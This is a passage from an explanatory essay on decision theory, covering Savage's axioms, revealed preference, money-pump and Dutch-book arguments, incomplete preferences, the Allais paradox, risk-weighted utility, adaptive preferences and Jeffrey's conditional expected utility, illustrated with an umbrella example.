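The agent is indifferent, so the test assigns a credence of 0.3 to someone who thinks rain is nearly as likely as not. The agent also satisfies Savage's condition that consequences be ranked the same way in every state, because halving every utility in rain leaves the order unchanged. We can infer a credence of 0.3 only if we also assume that a consequence is worth the same amount in every state, and no choice can show whether this assumption is true.

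It is also often false. Bradley gives the example of someone deciding whether to take a bus, where one consequence is paying for a ticket. This is usually a small expense, but it may be unaffordable after a medical emergency or an unexpected bill. Money is also the most obvious prize for a bet, so a man who would be poor if his firm failed might bet heavily on its failure without thinking it likely.

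The standard remedy is to describe consequences more fully, for example as "paying for a ticket when short of money". But Savage's agent then has to rank impossible acts that assign this consequence to states in which the agent has plenty of money. In a similar example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, lemonade is better on hot days, so the consequence should be "lemonade in hot weather". The agent then has to rank an act that provides "lemonade in hot weather" when the weather is cold. Describing consequences in more detail creates more of these impossible acts.

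The four consequences in the umbrella problem include the weather, so we could assign the rainy ones utilities of 3 and 0 and claim that these hold in every state. To distinguish an agent with these utilities and a credence of 6/13 in rain from the original agent, we could ask each to compare "a rainy walk under an umbrella, whatever the weather" with "an unencumbered dry walk if it rains, and a soaking if it is dry". The original agent prefers the first, by 6 to 3, while the other prefers the second, by about 4.6 to 3. But nobody can offer either act, so nobody could observe the choice.

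Jeffrey's 1965 theory avoids impossible acts by dropping the distinction between acts, states and consequences and treating propositions as the objects of both credence and desire. The desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by how probable each is if the proposition is true. For example, rain with an umbrella is one proposition, so the agent never has to consider it happening on a dry day. However, under the axioms that the mathematician Ethan Bolker used to prove a representation theorem for this theory, the same preferences may fit two probability functions that disagree even about which of two propositions is more likely.

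The philosopher James Joyce sees no reason to expect preferences alone to settle what someone believes. He suggests adding conditions on the agent's judgements about which events are more likely than others. If the umbrella agent judges rain exactly as likely as drawing a marked ticket from ten tickets, three of them marked, its credence in rain is 0.3. Unlike staking a prize on rain, this comparison does not involve the value of a prize.

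### Does a preference cause a choice?

If credences and utilities only summarise choices, we can use whichever of the two descriptions of the umbrella agent is more convenient, just as we can choose between metres and feet. But if credences and utilities describe the agent's state of mind, at most one of the two descriptions is true.

Binmore defends the first view. In his account, an observer learns what an agent chooses and then assigns the chosen option a higher utility. Saying that the agent chose an option because its utility was higher reverses this order, a mistake Binmore calls the causal utility fallacy. In the umbrella example, we give taking the umbrella the higher utility because the agent takes it, or would take it, when it could leave it behind.

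Hausman agrees with Binmore that utility causes nothing. Jill chooses a banana over an apple because she prefers it, not because it contains more utility, and the utility number records her preference. But unlike Binmore, Hausman thinks the preference itself is a subjective state that, combined with beliefs, causes choices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, most philosophers and decision theorists, including Franz Dietrich and Christian List, also think that preferences explain choices and are not identical with them.

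Hausman argues that economists need to consider people's preferences between outcomes they cannot choose. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Darcy has to decide whether to propose to Elizabeth. To predict what he will do, a game theorist must know that Darcy would rather she accepted than refused, but Darcy cannot choose her answer. A defender of revealed preference can say that Darcy prefers acceptance because he would choose it if he could. Hausman replies that hypothetical choices are no more observable than preferences, so appealing to them gives up Samuelson's reason for turning to choices.

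In *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, Lehtinen (2011) makes a related objection to Binmore's treatment of the prisoner's dilemma. To assign Adam's utilities, Binmore asks what Adam would do if he knew that Eve would not attack. If Adam would attack, Binmore gives attacking a peaceful opponent a higher utility than mutual peace. But players in the game never make this choice, because they don't know what the other will do. Lehtinen argues that if we can use choices the players never face, we must also accept that they would choose mutual peace over mutual attack if offered those two outcomes. He still thinks that both players should attack, because attacking is better whatever the other does. But he argues that the utilities must represent preferences the players already have, since their moves in the game can't define them.

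Binmore could accept this and say he is asking about separate one-person decisions made before anyone plays. That seems a reasonable way to fill in the table, but it relies on hypothetical choices, which depend on beliefs. Hausman imagines giving King Charles a blue button that would keep the United States in NATO and a red one that would take it out. We cannot predict which he would press unless we know what he thinks the buttons do.

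The same difficulty affects real choices. Researchers in Kenya estimated how much parents valued protecting their children from diarrhoea by looking at what they would pay to protect their water sources. This works only if we know what the parents believed about the causes of diarrhoea. A parent who had never connected it with water might pay nothing and still care a great deal about preventing it. The philosopher Johanna Thoma has proposed defining the options by the agent's beliefs about them, so that this parent chooses between "paying for cleaner water that makes no difference to health" and keeping the money. Hausman answers that we then need to know the agent's beliefs before we can say what the agent chose.

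Savage's theorem seems a better defence because it derives beliefs and preferences together from choices, but it assumes that a consequence is worth the same in every state, which choices cannot confirm. Choices also cannot reveal the beliefs of someone who is indifferent between all outcomes. This person would not care which event a prize depended on, but could surely still think rain more likely than snow. Savage excludes this case by requiring at least one strict preference.

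Ramsey moved from one side of this dispute towards the other. In 1926 he treated a degree of belief as something in the believer that helps cause action and can be measured. In a 1929 note, *Probability and Partial Belief*, he replaced this psychological reading with the view that the laws of probability are a consistency condition for the theory that we act to maximise expected utility.

Bradley separates two claims that revealed preference theory tends to conflate. The first is that a preference is only a disposition to choose. He rejects this because citing a preference could then neither explain nor justify a choice. "She took the umbrella because she preferred to" would mean only that she was disposed to take it. The second is that our knowledge of preferences rests ultimately on observing choices, which he thinks has much to recommend it. But the umbrella agent's choices fit a credence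 of 0.3 and a credence of 6/13 equally well, so finding out which it has requires other evidence, such as what the agent says about the weather when nothing is at stake.

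## Why should reason maximise expected utility?

An agent needs a rule for combining its utilities and credences to reach a choice. Maximising expected utility is one of several such rules, so anyone who says that reason requires it needs to give an argument.

### Rival rules

The least controversial rule is dominance, which rules out an action if another does at least as well in every state and better in some. Pascal's opening argument relied on it. But dominance doesn't settle whether to take the umbrella, because taking it is better if it rains and leaving it is better if it stays dry.

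Maximin is a very cautious rule that picks the action with the best worst outcome. An agent following it takes the umbrella because the worst outcome with it is worth 6 and the worst without it is worth 0. The agent would still take the umbrella if a dry walk without it were worth 1,000 instead of 10 and the chance of rain were one in a million.

The regret of an action in a given state is the best utility available in that state minus the utility the action gives. Minimax regret is the rule of choosing the action whose greatest regret is smallest. Leaving the umbrella has a regret of 6 if it rains, and taking it has a regret of 2 if it stays dry, so the agent takes the umbrella.

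Regret depends on what else the agent could have done. Suppose it could also go out in a new linen suit with no umbrella, which is worth 15 in dry weather and −2 in rain. The regrets become:

| | Regret if it rains | Regret if dry | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Leave it | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Wear the suit | 8 | 0 | 8 |

The agent now leaves the umbrella behind, although it would take the umbrella if the suit were at the cleaner's. This violates contraction consistency. The agent also lacks the excuse available to the diner who saw frog's legs on the menu, because the suit's availability is not evidence about the weather.

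Maximin and minimax regret do not use credences. This is an advantage for an agent that has no idea how likely rain is, but a drawback for one that has some idea.

One argument for maximising expected utility is that it produces more utility in the long run. Over 1,000 mornings, 300 of them rainy, always taking the umbrella gives a total utility of 7,400, while always leaving it gives 7,000. This is a good reason for someone who faces many similar choices and cares about the total. It is less useful to someone who chooses only once, because taking the umbrella will then give them either 6 or 8, not the average of 7.4.

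Another argument uses the representation theorems, which show that an agent whose preferences obey the axioms chooses as if it were maximising expected utility. This justifies maximising expected utility only if there is a reason to obey the axioms. A popular reason is that an agent that breaks them can be led into a sure loss.

### The money pump

Cyclic preferences can arise naturally. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three. When two cups taste the same, the drinker prefers the one with less sugar. But three lumps taste sweeter than one, and the drinker has a sweet tooth. So the drinker prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

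Suppose the drinker has the cup with one lump and will pay 1 for any swap to a preferred cup. The drinker pays 1 to exchange one lump for three, 1 to exchange three for two, and 1 to exchange two for one. The drinker now has the original cup again but is 3 poorer, and the trader can repeat the cycle.

The argument assumes that the drinker cares about money and prefers each new cup enough to pay for it. Gustafsson points out that someone who does not care about money does nothing irrational by giving it away. But the trader could then ask for something else the person values.

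Some philosophers defend cyclic preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Decision Theory* describes a buyer who compares one pair of cars mainly by speed, another by safety and a third by beauty, so the buyer's preferences may not be transitive. Larry Temkin and others see no reason why they should be. Broome replies that a fully described car should be equally desirable whichever car it is compared with.

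The money pump argument also applies to fewer agents than its advocates often suggest. Mongin (2012) observes in *The Extended Money Pump Argument* that it works against cycles of strict preference but not against other failures of transitivity. A drinker who cares only about taste is indifferent between a cup with one lump of sugar and a cup with two, and between two lumps and three, but prefers three to one. These preferences violate transitivity without forming a cycle of strict preferences. Mongin considers Gustafsson's extension to such cases the most interesting attempt. It replaces the cups with lotteries and adds a dominance principle.

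### Seeing the trap coming

A drinker who knows about all three offers in advance can avoid paying for all three swaps. At the last offer, the drinker would pay to exchange two lumps for one. Accepting the second offer therefore leads to one lump and a total loss of 3, while refusing it leaves three lumps and a loss of 1. The drinker prefers three lumps to one, and so refuses. Knowing this from the start, the drinker pays 1 for the first swap, which seems worth it, and stops there.

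Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, respond with a different pump, in which the payment comes first. The drinker again starts with one lump, and each acceptance ends the dealing:

1. Pay 1 and keep the cup with one lump.
2. If the drinker refused, swap it for two lumps.
3. If the drinker refused again, swap it for three lumps.

At the third offer, the drinker would take three lumps. The choice at the second offer is therefore between two lumps now and three later, and the drinker would take two. So refusing the first offer leads to two lumps. The drinker prefers having one lump and being 1 poorer to that outcome, and so pays 1 at the first offer, even though refusing all three offers would leave the drinker with the same one-lump cup for free.

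The agent suffers this loss because of its foresight, and that foresight has to be reasonable. Some earlier money pumps require an agent to trust that it will choose rationally even after it has chosen irrationally, an assumption that Gustafsson credits Binmore with challenging in 1987. The new pump avoids this problem because the recommended choice ends the dealing at once. A longer version extracts more than a million dollars, provided that adding a penny to each cup would not change the drinker's preferences.

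Gustafsson thinks the drinker could not simply resolve to refuse everything and stick to the plan. The drinker preferred three lumps to one when making the plan and still does at the third offer. Merely having made a plan is no reason to take the less preferred cup. This argument assumes that a rational choice depends only on what can still happen, a principle Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability.

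Arif Ahmed proposed another way to avoid exploitation in 2017. His agent avoids any path that may lead to an outcome it would not have picked from the full list at the start. The drinker would never pick "one lump, 1 poorer" when "one lump" is also on the list, so the drinker refuses to pay. Gustafsson objects that the drinker can see that refusing will lead to two lumps, which is worse by the drinker's own ranking. Ahmed answers that the drinker still avoids exploitation. Both are right, so the dispute is about whether rationality consists in following one's preferences at each step or in reaching an acceptable outcome.

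The essay *Rational choice* takes the second view. In its example, someone will accept one volt of pain for two dollars, and then another volt for another two dollars, but would refuse two volts for four dollars if offered them together. These preferences are circular, so whichever outcome the person ends up with, they prefer another. But if they would have been content to pick any of the three outcomes at the start, the essay counts them as rational, even if they admit that their preferences are circular and aren't troubled by it.

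### The Dutch book

A similar argument applies to credences. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain. It considers 0.6 a fair price for a bet that pays 1 if it rains, and also for a bet that pays 1 if it doesn't. It buys both for a total of 1.2. Exactly one of them pays, so the agent loses 0.2 whatever the weather. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book.

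If both credences were 0.4, a bookmaker would buy the two bets from the agent for 0.8, and the agent would have to pay out 1, again losing 0.2. Credences of 0.3 and 0.7 avoid both sure losses because they add up to 1.

An agent can refuse to bet. The argument assumes that it always stands ready to take one side or the other of any bet, and Binmore wonders whether any financier or industrialist has ever felt bound to do so. The argument can be restated without a bookmaker. The agent values the two bets at 1.2 in total when it considers them separately, but at 1 when it notices that together they always pay 1. That looks like a mistake even if no money changes hands. The restatement still assumes that two bets are worth the sum of their separate values, which is reasonable for small stakes but not for someone who could afford to lose only one of them.

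An agent can avoid every Dutch book and still have inaccurate credences, like the woman who felt lucky at roulette, so Binmore asks why consistency should matter so much. Physicists keep both quantum theory and relativity, even though they know the two contradict each other where they overlap, because each predicts well in its own domain. Binmore thinks a fuller account of rationality would have to weigh consistency against accuracy, which Savage's axioms do not mention.

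### Agents that cannot compare

Gustafsson uses money-pump arguments to defend all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, although for continuity he finds only something close to a money pump. His arguments for transitivity and independence assume completeness, so they might all fail for an agent that can leave some options unranked.

*There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) describes an agent that has no preference between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album. If the agent were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg. If it still has no preference after the dollar is added, it has a preferential gap, meaning that it has not ranked the two options, even as equal. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) gives the exact conditions under which such reasoning reveals incomplete preferences, and concludes that it need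 not reveal any obstacle to rational choice.

A simple money pump can exploit this agent. It does not prefer the egg to the album, so it can swap the egg for the album. It does not prefer the album to the egg minus a dollar, so it can then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar. If it makes both swaps, it loses a dollar, but nothing compels it to make either.

Thornley suggests that an agent can avoid the loss by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After giving up the egg, the agent may keep the album but may not accept the egg minus a dollar. This policy never makes a far-sighted agent act against its preferences. To do so, it would have to forbid an option for being worse than the egg when the only alternative was worse still. By transitivity of strict preference, both options would then be worse than the egg, and an agent that foresaw this would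 never have given the egg up.

Gustafsson has a more elaborate pump, which is meant to compel. The agent starts with the egg and receives up to four offers:

1. Pay 1 dollar and keep the egg.
2. If it refused, pay 2 dollars and keep the egg.
3. If it refused again, swap the egg for the album.
4. If it refused a third time, swap the egg for the album minus a dollar.

Accepting any offer ends the dealing. The agent has no preference between the egg and the album minus a dollar, so it might accept the fourth offer and get the album minus a dollar, when it could have had the album without losing the dollar at the third. Refusing the third offer cannot lead to anything it likes more than the album, so a cautious agent accepts it. At the second offer, the agent might pay 2 dollars, since it does not prefer the album to the egg minus 2 dollars. It therefore pays 1 dollar at the first offer to avoid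 the risk of paying 2.

Thornley's policy blocks the last step in this chain. An agent that has turned down the album won't accept the album minus a dollar, so it can refuse every offer and keep the egg. Gustafsson's general answer to such policies is that an option that is no longer available is a sunk cost, which gives the agent no reason to reject something it doesn't disprefer now. But the agent has no reason to accept that option either. Since the policy only selects among options that the agent's preferences permit, this seems enough to show that an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid the loss. Gustafsson would still say that accepting the album minus a dollar is not irrational at that point, and that a sound argument should not rely on a policy that rationality does not require.

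AI safety researchers commonly claim there are theorems showing that any agent not representable as an expected-utility maximiser is liable to choose dominated strategies, meaning strategies that are worse than an available alternative in one respect and better in none. Thornley finds no such theorem. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's do not concern losses. Dutch book arguments constrain an agent's credences but not its preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

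A critic replied under the post with a short theorem. It assumes that, for any two possible worlds, we can say how much an agent would pay to move from one to the other. If no round trip ever makes the agent pay a positive total, its preferences cannot be cyclic. Thornley accepted the proof but replied that avoiding cycles is a much weaker condition than maximising expected utility. The critic agreed that no theorem met Thornley's definition, but found the definition odd and doubted that earlier writers had meant anything so strong.

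### The Allais paradox

The French economist Maurice Allais attacked the theory with an example in the early 1950s. Imagine a draw from a hundred tickets, with prizes in millions of dollars:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lottery 2 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Lottery 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Lottery 4 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Many people choose lottery 1 over lottery 2, because it makes them rich for certain. They also choose lottery 4 over lottery 3, because a 10% chance of five million seems better than an 11% chance of one million. If they maximise expected utility, preferring lottery 1 to lottery 2 means that

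$$u(1) > 0.10\,u(5) + 0.89\,u(1) + 0.01\,u(0),$$

and subtracting $0.89\,u(1)$ from both sides gives

$$0.11\,u(1) > 0.10\,u(5) + 0.01\,u(0).$$

Preferring lottery 4 to lottery 3 means that

$$0.10\,u(5) + 0.90\,u(0) > 0.11\,u(1) + 0.89\,u(0),$$

and subtracting $0.89\,u(0)$ gives

$$0.10\,u(5) + 0.01\,u(0) > 0.11\,u(1).$$

The two results contradict each other, so no utilities fit both choices, however cautious the person is about money. In the table, both lotteries in each pair pay the same on tickets 12–100, so under Savage's sure-thing principle the person should ignore that column. Without that column, lotteries 1 and 3 are identical, and so are lotteries 2 and 4.

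Savage gave the popular answers when he met Allais in Paris. He later laid out the tickets in this way and asked what he would want if he knew that the draw would be one of the first eleven. He wanted the certain prize, so he switched from lottery 4 to lottery 3 and concluded that he had corrected an error. Binmore takes the episode as a model of how Savage meant people to use the theory. When they find that their choices are inconsistent, they should reconsider them. The axioms do not determine which choice to change, though. Savage could also have become consistent by keeping lottery 4 and switching from lottery 1 to lottery 2.

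The frequency of the pattern depends heavily on the experiment. Pavlo Blavatskyy, Andreas Ortmann and Valentyn Panchenko, in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox* (2022), pooled 81 experiments from 29 studies and called the finding fragile. The pattern tends to appear when the prizes are large and hypothetical, when the middle prize is close to the top one, and when experimenters present each lottery as a simple list of probabilities. It tends to reverse when the risky lotteries divide their probability equally between the best and worst prizes. These results matter for predicting behaviour with expected utility, but they do not settle whether a person who has studied the table and still wants lotteries 1 and 4 is making a mistake.

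### Caring about risk itself

The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that such a person can be rational. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), she adds a third ingredient to utilities and credences: a function $r$ that describes how much weight the agent gives to the chance of doing better than the worst outcome. For an action that yields a better outcome $y$ with probability $p$ and a worse outcome $x$ otherwise, the risk-weighted expected utility is

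$$REU = u(x) + r(p)\,[u(y) - u(x)].$$

If $r(p) = p$, this is ordinary expected utility. If $r(p) = p^2$, the agent discounts chances of improvement, and small chances most of all. With the original credence of 0.3 in rain, taking the umbrella scores $6 + 0.49 \times 2 = 6.98$ and leaving it scores $0.49 \times 10 = 4.9$. This agent takes the umbrella whenever its credence in rain is above about 0.13, whereas the ordinary maximiser takes it only above 0.25. Unlike the maximin agent, it leaves the umbrella behind when its credence in rain falls to 0.1.

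With more than two outcomes, the agent starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each improvement in turn, multiplied by $r(p)$, where $p$ is the chance of doing at least that well. If winning nothing is worth 0, one million 10 and five million 15, lottery 1 scores 10. Lottery 2 offers a 99% chance of at least 10 and a 10% chance of another 5, so it scores $0.9801 \times 10 + 0.01 \times 5 = 9.851$. Lottery 3 scores 0.121 and lottery 4 scores 0.15. The agent therefore prefers lottery 1 to lottery 2 and lottery 4 to lottery 3, as most people do.

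Bernoulli explained caution by saying that extra money is worth less to someone who already has more. Buchak thinks this leaves out another kind of caution. A person might value every dollar equally and still prefer 50 dollars for certain to a coin toss for 100 or nothing, because the guaranteed minimum matters to them. Expected utility theory lets agents differ in what they want and believe. Buchak holds that they may also reasonably differ in how much worse a minimum they will accept for a chance of something better.

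Gustafsson has a money pump for this agent too. The agent will get lottery 3 if a fair coin lands heads and lottery 2 if it lands tails. After the toss, a trader will offer to exchange lottery 3 for lottery 4, or lottery 2 for lottery 1, for 2 dollars. The agent will accept either exchange. Before the toss, however, it has a 5% chance of five million, a 50% chance of one million and a 45% chance of nothing, with or without the exchanges, so they would only cost it 2 dollars. If the trader offers beforehand to cancel the exchanges for 1 dollar, the agent therefore pays, though it could have kept the original gamble for free by refusing every offer.

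This argument compares gambles with the same chances and different costs, and Gustafsson notes that Buchak accepts a dominance principle strong enough to rank them. The argument therefore does not beg the question against her by assuming that risk is unimportant. Her best defence, which Gustafsson attributes to her and others in discussing cyclic preferences, is that the agent cannot, before the toss, make its later self refuse. The free option is then unavailable, and paying 1 dollar is the best the agent can do. Gustafsson replies that the agent's own preferences put the free option out of reach, and that he is criticising those preferences. Ulysses bound himself because he expected his preferences to change, but Buchak's agent pays to bind itself even though its preferences between the lotteries never change.

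### Can reason judge ends?

The coffee drinker could also escape the pump by refusing the first offer. A drinker who hates being pumped would do so, because they would rank "one lump and 1 poorer, when I could have kept it free" below two lumps. But describing outcomes this finely could excuse any choices, as it did Jack's circular preferences, so Gustafsson has to rule out this escape. He argues that it is irrational to care about being pumped for its own sake, and he acknowledges that this departs from a purely formal theory. The money-pump argument therefore depends on a judgement about what an agent may care about, which is the kind of judgement Hume said reason could not make.

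Derek Parfit thought we can often criticise preferences themselves as irrational. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagines a man who cares about his future in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to what will happen to him on any future Tuesday. Offered a choice between slight pain on Wednesday and agony on Tuesday, he chooses the agony. He has no false beliefs. He knows that pain on a Tuesday hurts as much as pain on any other day, and that he will be the one who suffers it. We can give him a utility function that assigns zero to pains on future Tuesdays, and he can maximise its expected value without error. Parfit says the man's preference is still irrational, because the day of the week is no reason to care less about agony.

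A money pump does not seem to explain what is wrong with this man's preferences, though a defender of consistency can try to construct one. On Monday he would pay to move an operation from Wednesday to Tuesday, and on Tuesday, once the pain is present, he would pay to move it back. But Gustafsson's pumps work on preferences that stay the same throughout, while this man's preferences change, and a change of preference is not irrational in itself. Nor does the possible loss of money seem to be what is wrong with choosing agony, since the choice would look just as strange if nobody were there to exploit it.

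Christine Korsgaard also attacks the restriction, arguing in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997) that a requirement to take the means to our ends cannot stand alone. If a person's end is merely whatever they are about to pursue, nobody can fail to pursue their ends, and the requirement is as empty as a rule to act on one's last appetite. Failure is possible only if the person's commitment to the end can survive a contrary desire. Korsgaard concludes that there must be some reason in favour of the end itself. A defender of the standard model can accept that ends are more than momentary impulses and still deny this conclusion. An agent can act against its settled ranking of outcomes, so the requirement has content whether or not the ranking is a good one.

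Binmore describes the rationality in Savage's axioms as a "thin notion", which asks only that decisions be consistent with one another. People who disagree about God or the value of a quiet life can therefore all apply the theory. If rationality also depended on a person's ends, they would first have to agree whose ethics was rational, and each side could call the other irrational instead of answering its arguments. *Rational choice* adds that a charge of irrationality should give the accused a reason to change that they can recognise as their own. By that standard, we cannot show that the man who ignores agony on Tuesdays is irrational merely by pointing to the agony, because he already knows about it and is unmoved. Those who accept the thin theory can still call his preference terrible, but they have to find their grounds outside the theory of choice.

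## Must options, beliefs and preferences be independent?

Under Binmore's thin notion of rationality, an agent may want anything, but its wants must not determine its beliefs. He requires an agent's preferences, beliefs and judgements of what is feasible to be independent of each other. He calls this Aesop's principle, after the fable in which a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides that they must be sour.

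### The fox's mistakes

The fox in the fable believes the grapes are sour because it cannot reach them. Its judgement of what it can do has shaped its belief about the world, though whether it can reach the grapes has no bearing on how they taste. The mistake does no harm while the grapes stay out of reach, but if a storm brings the branch down, the fox will leave ripe grapes uneaten.

Binmore imagines the same fox making other mistakes. It might let its preferences shape its judgement of the feasible set, deciding that chickens must be available because they taste better than grapes. It may then go hungry outside a locked henhouse when it could have been eating nuts. Or it might let its preferences shape its beliefs, deciding that the grapes it can reach must be ripe because it likes ripe grapes.

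To see what is wrong with this wishful thinking, suppose ripe grapes have a utility of 10 for the fox, sour grapes −10 and walking away 0, and the evidence supports a credence of 0.4 that the grapes are ripe. Eating them has an expected utility of $0.4 \times 10 - 0.6 \times 10 = -2$, so the fox should walk away. If its liking for ripe grapes raises its credence to 0.8, eating them has an expected utility of 6 and the fox eats. It has then counted its liking twice, once in the utility of 10, where it belongs, and again in the credence.

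In *Game Theory*, Binmore (2007) writes that the first principle of rational thought is "never to allow your preferences to influence your ...". He thinks people break this rule when they dislike the conclusion that two rational players in a prisoner's dilemma will both attack, and so invent arguments for a more pleasant conclusion.

Aesop's principle that options, beliefs and preferences should be independent is plausible only if it allows one element to serve as evidence about another. If other foxes eat the ripe grapes they can reach, the grapes still hanging low are probably sour, and a fox that infers this is reasoning well. A diner also reasons well if he orders steak after seeing frog's legs on the menu and inferring that the kitchen is good.

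Feasibility is harder to separate from belief. A fox that is sure it can reach the grapes may jump higher than one that has doubts, and the extra height may be what lets it reach them. We could treat working up confidence as an action, much as Pascal's reader could go to mass. But then the fox is choosing a belief for its benefits, which the principle forbids, even though the belief would turn out to be true.

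### Adaptive preferences

A fox could also see the grapes as they are and stop wanting them. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster uses the term adaptive preferences for those that people form by unintentionally adjusting what they want to what they can have. The fox would probably deny that it had adjusted anything.

Elster contrasts this with deliberate character planning, in which people change their own desires on purpose. Mongin (1991), in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, gives the examples of the Stoics and Buddhists, who act on a preference about which preferences to have. Ulysses, by contrast, changed his options and left his desires alone. Elster expects that people who adapt without meaning to will tend to run down what they can't have, often too much, while people who plan their characters will learn to think better of what they can have.

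Mongin points out that this difference is hard to express in terms of utility. Suppose the fox values grapes at 8 and nuts at 5. If it disparages the grapes, their value might fall to 3 while nuts stay at 5. If it learns to love nuts, their value might rise to 10 while grapes stay at 8. Adding 5 to both values in the first case gives the values in the second, and since the zero of a utility scale is arbitrary, the two cases represent the same preferences. Comparing both foods with chicken would help only if we knew that the fox's feelings about chicken had stayed the same.

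Adaptive preferences are a problem for any theory that measures how well off people are by whether they get what they want. A planner might have one bunch of grapes to give to either a fox that has always lived by the vine and loves grapes, or a fox that has lived behind a fence and thinks they are sour. A planner who counts only satisfied wants will give the grapes to the fox by the vine and conclude that the fenced fox has lost nothing. But the fenced fox thinks grapes are sour only because it expects never to get any. As Elster says, this makes it difficult to justify the allocation by appealing to that fox's preferences.

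Elster's main historical case is the Industrial Revolution. Once people imagined a fairer industrial society, they thought less of the one they had. A utilitarian who compares satisfaction before and after industrialization might conclude that it had made them worse off, but Elster suggests that their preferences had become more autonomous, his term for desires that a person has come to hold in the right way.

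Mongin objects that Elster needs to know how people ranked $z$ before industry existed, when they could hardly have imagined it. He also objects that Elster's tests for autonomy give conflicting results. Under one test, we can presume that people are autonomous if they would prefer something to the best option they can get, which was true of people who wanted $z$. Under another, a preference between two options is not autonomous if it reverses when the feasible set changes, and in Elster's example the ranking of $x$ and $y$ does reverse.

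An adaptive preference would be hard to detect from the fox's choices. A fox that has stopped liking grapes can still rank everything consistently, and because the grapes are out of reach, its low opinion of them never affects a choice. Applied to preferences, Aesop's principle therefore requires something that Savage's axioms do not. Elster accepts that this requirement goes beyond consistency, because he considers consistency too weak a test of rational desire and ethical goodness too strong.

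A more modest defence of the principle is that economic explanations depend on it. Economists explain changes in what people buy by changes in prices and incomes, which alter the feasible set. As Mongin notes, this works only if preferences stay the same. A shopper who comes to dislike bread whenever its price rises may be reasonable, but an economist who assumes fixed preferences will predict that shopper's purchases badly.

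### An umbrella is worth more in the rain

Most people would rather have an umbrella when it rains than when it is dry. What they want therefore appears to depend on the state of the world, which seems to violate Aesop's principle.

Binmore replies by separating intrinsic preferences from instrumental ones. An agent has an intrinsic preference for something it wants for its own sake, and an instrumental preference for something it wants because of what it expects to follow. Preferences about carrying an umbrella are almost always instrumental. The agent at the door prefers to take the umbrella when its credence in rain is above 0.25 and to leave it when its credence is lower. This preference should depend on beliefs, because the agent forms it by combining its beliefs with its ranking of consequences. Aesop's principle applies only to that ranking.

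This reply works only if the consequences include everything about the state that the agent cares about. "Having an umbrella" does not qualify as a consequence, because its value changes with the weather. If we replace it with "umbrella-on-a-wet-day" and "umbrella-on-a-dry-day", the agent can value the first at 6 and the second at 8, whatever it believes about the weather.

This redescription has the same cost as "lemonade in hot weather" did, because Savage's agent must also rank impossible acts, such as one that gives "umbrella-on-a-wet-day" on a dry day. Of the 16 acts in the umbrella problem, only $2 \times 2 = 4$ match each kind of weather with a consequence that could occur in it. More generally, if there are $k$ states and each has $n$ consequences of its own, the proportion of acts that are possible is

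$$\frac{n^k}{(kn)^k} = \frac{1}{k^k},$$

which is one in 27 for three states and one in 3,125 for five.

Savage needs some of these impossible acts. He defines a preference between two consequences as a preference between constant acts, which give the same consequence in every state. So an agent that ranks "umbrella-on-a-dry-day" above "umbrella-on-a-wet-day" prefers an act that guarantees the first, even in a downpour, to an act that guarantees the second. After the redescription, every constant act in the umbrella problem is impossible, because it would require a contradiction such as a dry day in the rain. An agent can consider an act that nobody offers, such as winning a fortune if it rains, but it is unclear what it would be comparing if it tried to rank a contradictory one.

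Savage suggested that consequences might be called "states of the person", as opposed to states of the world. Modica (1991), in *Neo-Bayesian Decision Making with Subjective Models*, takes this to mean that "umbrella in the rain" is not a proper consequence, because it mentions the weather. He also rejects "umbrella", because it does not describe the condition a person is in. He suggests "getting pleasantly wet" as a better example, since this can result from a cold shower in hot weather or a hot shower in cold weather.

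We could also describe the umbrella problem this way, with consequences such as being comfortable, burdened or soaked. A burst pipe can soak an agent on a dry day, and a taxi can keep the agent comfortable on a wet one, so the constant acts are no longer contradictory. But comfort is partly a feeling, and economists turned to choices to avoid relying on feelings. The method also doesn't suit the parent who leaves the umbrella for his daughter, because he cares whether she gets wet, and no description of his own comfort includes that.

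In a letter to the mathematician Robert Aumann, which Modica quotes, Savage wrote that an ultimate analysis of consequences "might seem desirable, but probably it does not exist". Jeffrey's theory avoids the impossible acts and also drops Savage's assumption that the state does not depend on what the agent does.

### When the state depends on the action

Weirich (2024), in *Causal Decision Theory*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a student who is deciding whether to study for an exam. If he is going to pass, he reasons, studying is a waste of effort. If he is going to fail, it is also a waste of effort. So he should not study. Suppose passing is worth 10 to him and studying costs him 2:

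| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 8 | −2 |
| Don't study | 10 | 0 |

Not studying is better in both columns, but this argument for not studying is obviously bad because studying makes him more likely to pass. Pascal's dominance argument avoids this mistake because nothing the gambler does can affect whether God exists.

Jeffrey deals with the problem by using conditional probabilities. Let $p(b \mid a)$ be the agent's credence in state $b$ given that it takes action $a$. Then the value of the action is

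$$V(a) = \sum_{b \in B} p(b \mid a)\, u(D(a,b)).$$

If the student's chance of passing is 0.8 when he studies and 0.3 when he doesn't, studying is worth $0.8 \times 8 + 0.2 \times (-2) = 6$ and not studying is worth $0.3 \times 10 = 3$, so he should study. When the states do not depend on the action, $p(b \mid a)$ equals $p(b)$ and the formula reduces to ordinary expected utility.

Savage's framework can reach the same answer if we choose better states. Passing is partly the student's own doing, so it shouldn't count as a state of the world at all. What he can't control is how the result depends on his studying:

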